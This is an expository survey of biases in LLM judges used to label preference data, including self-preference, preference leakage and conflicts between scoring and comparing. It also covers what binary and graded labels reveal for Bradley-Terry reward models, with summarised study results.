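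Style seems to be part of the cause of self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' responses in the same lively style, the self-preference of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Another explanation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Wataoka and colleagues (2024), is that judges prefer predictable text, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

### Does a more capable judge favour itself less?

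Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models in a way that filters out judges that are only guessing:

1. Each model answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
3. Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.
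4. For a baseline, each model compared pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers named one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times.
5. Self-preference is the first rate minus the baseline.

A separate test used 100 pairs with a large gap in quality, to check whether each model could recognise the better answer at all. Some of the results were:

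| Judge | Correct on clear pairs | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 0.74 | 0.43 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 0.57 | 0.34 | +0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 0.40 | 0.37 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0.19 | 0.42 | −0.23 |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. A model's capability did little to predict which group it fell into. Of the thirteen models that were right on at least 80% of the clear pairs, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. The two DeepSeek models in the table recognised the better answer equally well but differed greatly in self-preference. Being large enough to judge competently removes the apparent bias that comes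 from guessing, but a developer still has to test each model for the bias that remains.

Because the choice of target is arbitrary, the baseline is roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It corrects for verdicts that flip with the order, but not for a general taste that matches the judge's own style. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to prefer itself. The scores also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those models overrated Claude's answers, Claude would have been right to prefer the others.

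In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise found large biases that differed from judge to judge. They propose a method, requiring no labelled data, for reducing disagreement between judges. Judges that agree more are not necessarily more accurate, since they may share a bias.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This lowered the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

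Self-preference matters most when a dataset mixes responses from several models and one of them is the judge. If both responses in a pair come from the same model, a judge's bias toward that model gives neither an advantage.

### Related models and preference leakage

A judge may also favour models that resemble it, such as others from the same developer. The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family, as Chen and colleagues did with their gold judges, but connections are easy to miss. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude the families of their two scoring models, but one of the scoring models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is made by Google, as are two of the models they tested, from the Gemma series. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate a judge's preference for related models from its preference for itself.

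Preference leakage, a less visible form of the problem, happens when a judge favours a model trained on data written by the judge or a related model. For example, a developer might have a large model write example answers, train a small model to imitate them, and then use the large model to judge the small one. The judge may reward the small model for phrasing and structure it learned from the large one. The developer could conclude from a high score that the training worked, when part of the score reflects this resemblance.

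One way to test whether judges favour models trained on their own answers is to train two copies of a model, one on answers from model X and the other on answers from model Y, and have both X and Y judge the copies against each other. Suppose the copy trained on X's answers wins 60% of the time when X judges and 45% when Y judges. Any real difference in quality between the copies should affect both judges' results, so the 15-point gap suggests that at least one judge favours the copy trained on its own answers. An independent judge or a panel of people could help show which.

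When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data, self-preference fell in both, probably because their responses became more alike and each judge had fewer familiar features to favour. Shared training data can therefore make a judge fairer between two models while giving both an advantage over models trained on other data. To avoid preference leakage, a developer needs to know which model wrote the training data as well as which company made the judge.

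### Language

A judge has a language bias if its standards or its accuracy change with the language of the response. A researcher can test for this by damaging a good response in a known way, such as by changing a correct date, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. Repeating the test with translations of the same pairs shows in which languages accuracy drops. The test needs no human preference labels because the researcher already knows which response is worse.

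Judges can be much less reliable in languages with little training text, and there is little evidence about how large their other biases are in these languages. Norman and colleagues used only English benchmarks, Yang and colleagues worked mainly in English, and both warn that their results may not apply to other languages. A developer who labels multilingual data should check how well the judge agrees with native speakers in each language, because an average dominated by English would hide a failure in the others.

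### What combined remedies achieve

Soumik's combined method puts a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, asks in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. It reached the highest agreement with human labels of any method in the study on MT-Bench, 71.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures below compare it with the plain prompt, and with step-by-step reasoning alone on LLMBar:

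| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |

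The MT-Bench figures look low partly because Soumik counted ties as a third answer. People had called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, so a judge that never declared a tie could score at most about 76%. The gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the number of comparisons in the study. Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, roughly a fifteenth as much as Claude with the same method.

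The LLMBar results are probably the more useful guide for binary training labels, because the benchmark credits a judge for choosing the better response. Reasoning alone is a safer default than the combined method, because it matched or beat the plain prompt for every judge on both sets.

With the combined method, Claude's agreement on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 percentage points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown was almost unchanged, at 0.74. A developer who measured only agreement would miss this bias, and a reward model trained on Claude's labels could still learn to favour markdown.

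Adding more judges helps little when they share the same errors, as with Kohli's panel of nine. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This would not remove a bias that nearly all the judges share, such as the preference for markdown among four of Soumik's five judges.

### Auditing a judge

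In October 2026, Google published three-part guidance on auditing LLM judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. One part is to have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary, since large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Another is to compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa.

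The third part is to use several evaluators. Each can score a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the accuracy score. Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same output and comparing their assessments. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having judges choose separately on five criteria, which gives some support for scoring each criterion separately. Putting each criterion in its own prompt also avoids the effect of criterion order that Xu and colleagues found.

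Repeating the same prompt is a weak check for bias, since Qwen 3 8B passed it almost perfectly but had the worst position bias of 21 judges. Norman and colleagues recommend that developers also swap the order of the responses and test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on objectively correct answers. They recommend treating high repeatability as a sign of reliability only if position bias is below 0.10.

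Neither audit includes pairs that differ only in length or formatting. Soumik has released 375 test pairs that cover position, length, markdown and self-preference. A developer can run a new judge on them without collecting human labels. The set can detect a bias as strong as Gemini's preference for markdown, but it is too small to measure a slight one.

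## Do scoring and comparing give the same answer?

A judge can give response A a score of 5 and response B a score of 4, and then choose B when comparing the two directly. Developers often assume this won't happen when they turn scores into binary preferences by treating the higher-scoring response as the winner. If the judge would have picked the other response in a direct comparison, the policy's training depends on whether the developer asked for scores or a comparison.

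### GPT-3.5 and human labellers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores and comparisons for the same responses. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 scored each response on its own from 1 to 7, then compared the responses in pairs, in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. People labelled a smaller set in the same two ways.

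The two labels conflicted on 58% of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5, and on 59.4% of 500 pairs for people. Most of the conflicts involved a tie on one side:

| | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same result both ways | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie by score, winner by comparison | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Winner by score, tie by comparison | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Outright contradictions were therefore much rarer than you would expect from the headline figures. But the agreement is also weaker than it looks, because ties were so common that many matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to only 0.06 between the two kinds of label for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for people. Among pairs where both methods gave a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% for people.

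Some of this is ordinary disagreement over similar responses. GPT-3.5 gave most of Alpaca's responses a 5 or a 6. A fourth person who compared pairs that three others had already compared agreed with the majority only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The conflicts were also concentrated on pairs that the labellers considered close in quality.

Bansal and colleagues then trained two reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, one on the scores and one on the comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, once by comparing and once by scoring. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

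| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The reward model trained on comparisons had a clear lead when people compared responses. When people scored them instead, the model trained on scores led by 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to mean much. The results were similar when GPT-3.5 replaced the human evaluators. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the policy has improved.

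### Two kinds of inconsistency

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem and offers a partial remedy. A judge shows score-comparison inconsistency when its scores and its direct comparison give different results for a pair. As in the earlier study, a tie in one but not the other counts as a conflict.

Transitivity inconsistency means the judge's comparisons do not fit any ranking. Suppose a third response, C, to the question about the wine-stained shirt says only to soak the shirt in cold water overnight. The judge prefers A to B because A warns against the dryer, B to C because B says what to do if the stain remains, and C to A because C is shorter. Each verdict has a plausible reason, but together they form a cycle. Ties can cause a similar problem when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

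If a judge's comparisons form a cycle, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, score-comparison inconsistency is unavoidable. Scores can't form a cycle, so any scores the judge gives A, B and C will contradict at least one of the three comparisons.

The researchers tested judges on responses to 580 questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from real users. In the ordinary method, the judge scored each response by writing a number from 1 to 5. For comparisons, the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, and the result was a tie if the two verdicts differed.

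| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons, ordinary method | Same, TrustJudge | Sets of five that break transitivity, ordinary method | Same, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

The transitivity violation rates look high partly because a set of five responses contains ten groups of three, and the whole set counts as a violation if any one group is. For Llama-3.1-70B, violations in about 2% of the groups of three could produce the 15.22% rate.

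### How TrustJudge reduces the conflicts

TrustJudge uses a 100-point scale and takes the expected score instead of the most likely one. Both changes break ties, which count as conflicts when the direct comparison has a winner.

Most of the gain comes from using the probabilities. G-Eval, an earlier method, weights each score by its probability and sums the results, without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. It lowered Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate from 23.32% to 15.77%. In a separate test of TrustJudge's parts, expected scores lowered that model's rate to 17.08% on the 5-point scale and 17.94% on the 100-point scale. GPT-4o did better on the 100-point scale, with a rate of 24.01% compared with 25.50% on the 5-point scale.

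For comparisons, TrustJudge adds up the judge's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ordinary method produces two contradictory verdicts and records a tie, while TrustJudge picks A. Most of the transitivity violations came from ties, so removing doubtful ties removes most of them.

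Greater consistency improved accuracy only modestly for the stronger judges. Llama-3.1-70B's transitivity violations fell by 71%, but the share of its comparisons that matched the human-checked answers rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Llama-3.2-3B's share rose more, from 72.1% to 78.9%. The researchers also used DPO to train small policies on pairs labelled with either 5-point scores or TrustJudge's scores. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, TrustJudge's scores raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.1% to 20.5% for a Llama policy and from 16.8% to 18.5% for a Qwen policy.

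A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gave conflicting scores and comparisons on 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. The result comes from one small model, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that reasoning makes judges more coherent.

### How common are cycles?

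Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5's verdicts broke transitivity on 21% to 23% of instructions however far apart the models were, probably because it could not detect the differences in quality and its biases decided the verdicts instead.

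Because of contradictions like these, a leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent may order them differently if the opponent changes. When the researchers compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, the correlation with human rankings rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that trying six different prompt templates for the judge brought little improvement, and proposes removing the contradictory preferences from the data used to train judges.

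True cycles are rare in more recent judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-3-12B, on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty and 200 graded student essays. It found no cycle in which the judge picked a winner in all three comparisons. Nearly all the violations involved two ties and a winner, a pattern that appeared in 4% to 29% of groups of three. This can be reasonable. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a judge may miss both small differences but notice the larger one between A and C.

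Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a label changes its penalty by exactly the gap between the two rewards, so a wrong label has little effect when the gap is small. This fits their data from 12 combinations of judge and text collection, where consistency on pairs that people ranked far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the judge's ranking. The correlation was only 0.25 for close pairs and −0.61 for transitivity violations, though the −0.61 was not statistically significant with so few data points.

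The argument is less reassuring for training data, where close pairs are common. If a judge decides all of them by length or tone, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference.

### Evidence in favour of scoring

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features mislead judges under each protocol. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes unchanged. The researchers counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

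Across four Llama and Qwen judges, comparisons flipped on about 35% of pairs and scores on about 9%. The judges with 70 billion or more parameters were roughly as easy to mislead as those with 3 billion. Some flips may have been justified, because a newer model rewrote the original answers from 2023 models and could have made them clearer. But clearer writing should have raised the scores too, so it does not easily explain the gap.

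In a second experiment, both responses followed all of the prompt's formatting rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but when comparing them, declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. This test favors scoring, since a judge that gives full marks to every acceptable response would pass it.

A variation with real differences in quality provides stronger evidence. In each pair, one response followed all three rules and the other broke at least one. Scoring and comparing both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scores barely changed.

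Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found the same weakness on misleading pairs but the opposite result on ordinary ones. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse response looks attractive but fails to follow the instruction, and 1,131 pairs from MT-Bench:

| Judge | LLMBar, scoring | LLMBar, comparing | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
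| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was better at scoring than at comparing on both sets. For the others, the advantage of scoring on misleading pairs shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current frontier judges. But the large judges in the flip experiment showed no such progress, and neither study covers the newest models.

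### Evidence in favour of comparing

The MT-Bench figures partly reflect ties, because the researchers used written scores there and counted equal scores as a tie. They therefore repeated the test with expected scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where one response is always better. Comparing still beat scoring for all four judges in the table, by 4 to 12 points.

Comparing most clearly beats scoring when two responses share a score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to real users' prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but it declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared the same pairs directly. Its comparisons were 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response.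 In the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, people also preferred one of two equally scored responses in 45.5% of cases.

A second weakness of GPT-5's scores was that they correlated less with the reference labels among responses to the same prompt (0.27) than across all responses (0.47). The scores were better for identifying which prompts had received good answers than for picking the best answer to a prompt, which is what preference data depends on. GPT-5.2 did much better on a sample of 500 prompts, with correlations of 0.70 within prompts and 0.87 overall.

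In a stricter test, where Landesberg had judges pick the best of four responses and took the number of tokens into account, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. Comparisons produce ties too. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of text passages and found that verdicts changed with the order of the passages often enough to leave 24% to 45% of pairs tied. Ties were more common among passages of similar relevance.

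A judge may also name a winner with little reason to prefer it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two good responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the task's most common verdict. Yet the average scores of the two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. The study is small and deliberately used closely matched responses, but it shows how a binary label can hide a judge's uncertainty.

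### Why the protocols disagree

Coarse scales explain many of the conflicts that involve ties. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about half of GPT-3.5's conflicts were pairs that received equal scores but had a clear winner when compared directly. TrustJudge's finer scores removed about a third of Llama-3.1-70B's conflicts. Rounding can turn a small difference into a tie but can't reverse it, so the pairs with opposite winners need another explanation.

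Jeong and colleagues propose that a direct comparison draws the judge's attention to whatever contrasts most between the two responses. They compare this to an interviewer who might favour the more fluent of two candidates for a technical job, even though the other has stronger technical skills. They read the judge's reasoning for 100 wrong comparisons, and in 64 the judge had correctly described the worse response's flaws but still chosen that response.

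They tested the idea with PRePair, in which the judge analyses each response in a separate prompt and then chooses between the two using both analyses. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2%. When GPT-3.5 could see both responses while writing the analyses, accuracy reached only 37.6%. The benefit therefore came from analysing the responses separately, which is good evidence that contrast was the problem for this judge. GPT-4o scored 86.2% whether it analysed the responses separately or together, and 85.9% with a plain comparison, so contrast explains little of its remaining error.

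A judge's preference between two responses can depend on a third response in the prompt, even when the third is irrelevant to that comparison. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rank three responses, then replaced one and asked again. The model's preference between the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last, and in 13.5% when it came first.

A third proposed cause is that standards drift when a judge scores responses separately. A person who scores hundreds of responses may become stricter or more lenient. An LLM judge normally starts afresh with each prompt, so it cannot drift in this way. Its scores can still vary from one attempt to the next. But the researchers read both kinds of label from the judge's probabilities, so random variation cannot explain why irrelevant features changed comparisons so much more than scores. Drift seems the weakest of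 the three explanations for AI judges.

### Combining the protocols

PRePair improved all six judges' accuracy on misleading pairs but did not help on ordinary ones. On MT-Bench, it left GPT-4o's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered GPT-4o mini's from 67.2% to 64.1%. It requires an extra prompt to analyze each response, although a developer who compares many responses to the same question can reuse the analyses. The protocol with the best average in *REIFE* works similarly, which suggests that the approach is useful beyond these two datasets.

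In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to be consistent between scoring responses and comparing them. They first trained it to imitate judgements that followed a rubric, then used DPO to teach it to prefer sound judgements over ones swayed by order, length or formatting. Finally, they had it score and compare the same responses and trained it with GRPO, giving it a higher reward when the results agreed.

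The scores and comparisons of the version with 8 billion parameters agreed on 65.5% of the test examples. That is only about 5 percentage points more than the 60.6% of the model it started from, on a test built in the same way as the training data, and about a third of the examples still conflicted. For seven other models, including DeepSeek-V3, agreement was between 46% and 54%. On a separate test, training raised agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the last stage, which rewarded consistency, it was 74.5%, so that stage seems to have improved accuracy a little.

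Consistency is a risky goal on its own, because a judge that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent. Conflicts between scores and comparisons tend to occur on close pairs, so a developer can reasonably drop the conflicting pairs from the training data, label them as near ties, or send them to a person.

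## What does a graded label say that a binary preference does not?

The same binary preference can describe very different pairs of responses. Suppose a judge labels three pairs of answers about the wine-stained shirt:

| Pair of answers | Binary preference | Graded preference | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound, the first more complete | First is better | Slightly better | 4 and 3 |
| The first sound, the second would ruin the shirt | First is better | Much better | 4 and 1 |
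| Both poor, the first less vague | First is better | Slightly better | 2 and 1 |

The binary preference is the same in every row. The graded preference differs only in the second row, and only the scores distinguish the first row from the third. Whether the missing detail matters depends on how the developer uses the labels.

### Whether both responses are good or bad

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the gap between two rewards, so binary preferences cannot show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Rewards of 2 and 1 fit the labels exactly as well as rewards of −3 and −4. This shift can differ between prompts, so a developer could add 5 to the reward of every poem and subtract 5 from the reward of every medical answer without changing the fit.

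This gap in the data does little harm when the goal is to find the best policy. A policy's total expected reward is the sum, over all prompts x and responses y, of π(y|x) r(x, y), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y. The probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, so adding a constant b(x) to every reward for a prompt raises every policy's total by the same amount. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that two sets of rewards rank all policies identically exactly when

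r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a. The constant b can vary from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a has to be the same for all of them.

A developer does need to know how good the answers are to make other decisions, such as whether to discard pairs in which both are bad, or whether to send a question to a person when the policy has no acceptable answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models, collects some of this information by offering a "both are bad" button alongside those for a winner and a tie. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Among votes that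 named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so changes in who voted cannot fully explain the rise. A "bad" label therefore meant something different in 2023 than in 2024, while the binary preferences kept their meaning. Chen and colleagues corrected for most of the drift by measuring how votes on other unchanged models had moved in the same month, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points to 0.19. An AI judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt should not drift this way, but replacing it with a newer model could cause a similar shift.

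*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings with comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of borderline quality. In a simple version where raters give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the probability of a thumbs-up is σ(r_A − t), where r_A is the response's reward and t is the borderline reward, estimated from the data. If t is 0, a response with a reward of 2 gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time, and one with a reward of −3 only 5%. The ratings show how far each response is above or below the borderline, and the comparisons separate responses of similar quality.

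A developer can also ask for comparisons between answers to different prompts, which help put the rewards for those prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when the answers to a single prompt were very similar.

### How large the difference is

Since a reward model infers the size of a gap from how often labels disagree, it needs some disagreement to work with. The table shows the average Bradley-Terry penalty per label for several gaps between A's reward and B's:

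| Reward gap | Predicted chance that A wins | Penalty if 73% of labels favour A | Penalty if all labels favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.583 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.667 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.357 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.700 | 0.00005 |

When every label favours A, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. Its slope at a gap of d is −1 / (1 + e^d), which is negative for every d, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice, the final gap depends on when training stops and on the many other pairs the reward model has to fit, not on how much better the judge thought A was.

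If an AI judge gives each pair one binary label, and would give the same label again if asked, the label doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is. The judge gives the same label whether the rejected answer is slightly less complete or would ruin the shirt. Consistency is usually desirable in a judge, but an erratic judge could be more informative here if its errors become rarer as the difference between the answers grows.

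Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, comparisons reveal the sizes of differences in reward if the judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparisons without errors reveal only the order. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, or else 10, 2 and 1. A judge that never errs gives the same labels in both cases, while a Bradley-Terry judge prefers the first response to the second 73% of the time when the first has a reward of 3 and 99.97% of the time when it has a reward of 10. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the exact form of the errors and on repeated labels for every pair.

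Neither condition is safe to assume. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, and repeated labels can still mislead. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two improvements would get similar gaps, although the medical one matters far more.

If inattentive raters notice only half of a real difference of 2, their votes look like those of attentive raters judging a difference of 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choices alone cannot separate the reward from the rater's attention and default habits, such as preferring familiar formats. When a habit is stronger than the difference the rater noticed, the fitted rewards can rank the two responses in the wrong order.

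### Combining raters who disagree

Suppose 100 people compare A and B. Sixty prefer A slightly, with a strength of 1, and 40 prefer B strongly, with a strength of 3. A majority vote picks A. Counting preferences for A as positive and preferences for B as negative, the mean strength is

(60 × 1 − 40 × 3) / 100 = −0.6

which picks B. Trained only on binary labels from this group, a reward model would give A the higher reward by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

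The mean is meaningful only if a strength of 3 represents three times as much as a strength of 1, and represents the same amount for every rater. If the 40 people who chose B simply use bigger numbers, so that their 3 equals everyone else's 1, the corrected mean is +0.2 and A wins. Raters also have to answer honestly, but anyone who knows that a developer will average the strengths has a reason to exaggerate. Even with perfect numbers, deciding that a minority's strong preference should outweigh a majority's weak one is a value judgement.

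A common way to correct for differences in how raters use the scale is to divide each rater's numbers by that rater's own standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do for their labels. But this also removes real differences in how much raters care, and a developer cannot tell from the numbers alone which of the two they have removed.

Scores on unknown scales still contain some information beyond each rater's ranking. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) considers two items randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1. Otherwise, the better item scores 0.3 and the worse one 0.7. Always choosing the item with the higher score is therefore right half the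 time, no better than guessing.

Wang and Shah instead choose the higher-scoring item with a probability that increases with the gap g between the scores, for example

½ (1 + g / (1 + g))

This rule picks the better item 72% of the time under the first assignment and 36% under the second, or 54% on average. It works because the gap between the scores is larger when the better item has the higher score. The rule provably beats guessing for any pair of scales, as long as each reviewer gives better items higher scores. This refutes the claim that uncalibrated scores are worthless, but the advantage in this example is small.

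Binary preferences also cause problems when raters differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if a person chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, many repeated comparisons from that person would reveal their rewards up to a constant, but single comparisons from many different people would not reveal each person's rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against each other, and says it can reward raters for answering strategically.

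Pairwise data can hide whether people disagree. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, as it would be if everyone chose at random. Asking each person to rank all three would reveal the two groups, because only two of the six possible orders would appear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise preferences cannot identify the mix of opinions in a varied group, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

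Using a single AI judge avoids having to match one rater's scale to another's, but the steps on the judge's scale may still be unequal, and a 3 may not represent the same amount on every prompt. It also replaces the 100 people with one opinion. If the judge labels A "slightly better", the label doesn't show that 40 people strongly prefer B, unless the developer asks the judge to estimate how opinions are divided.

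The problem of different scales also arises with a panel of AI judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored solutions to math problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while Qwen3-235B gave scores mostly near 10. If these scores were averaged, the GPT-OSS scores would largely determine the ranking because they vary more.

### When order alone cannot identify the best model

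Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only binary preferences can always choose the best model. Their proof uses two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. One developer values the medical improvement at 10 and the poetic one at 1, while another values them at 1 and 10. Both developers would label the two pairs identically, but the first should choose model 1 and the second should choose model 2. A method that uses only the labels has to return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

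The theorem covers a single developer's preferences, so it holds even when raters agree. It depends on a trade-off, because if some available model gave both the better medical answer and the better poem, the binary labels would be enough to find it. Such trade-offs seem to occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked 100 validation examples, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

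The proof also assumes that labels contain no errors and compare answers to the same prompt, so it is compatible with the finding that Bradley-Terry errors reveal the sizes of preferences. Even without errors, binary choices between gambles can reveal these sizes too. Suppose a rater is indifferent between getting response B for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the better response A and a 75% chance of the worse response C. B's value is then a quarter of the way from C's to A's. Skalse and colleagues include this kind of choice in their analysis, but labeling a large dataset this way would be laborious.

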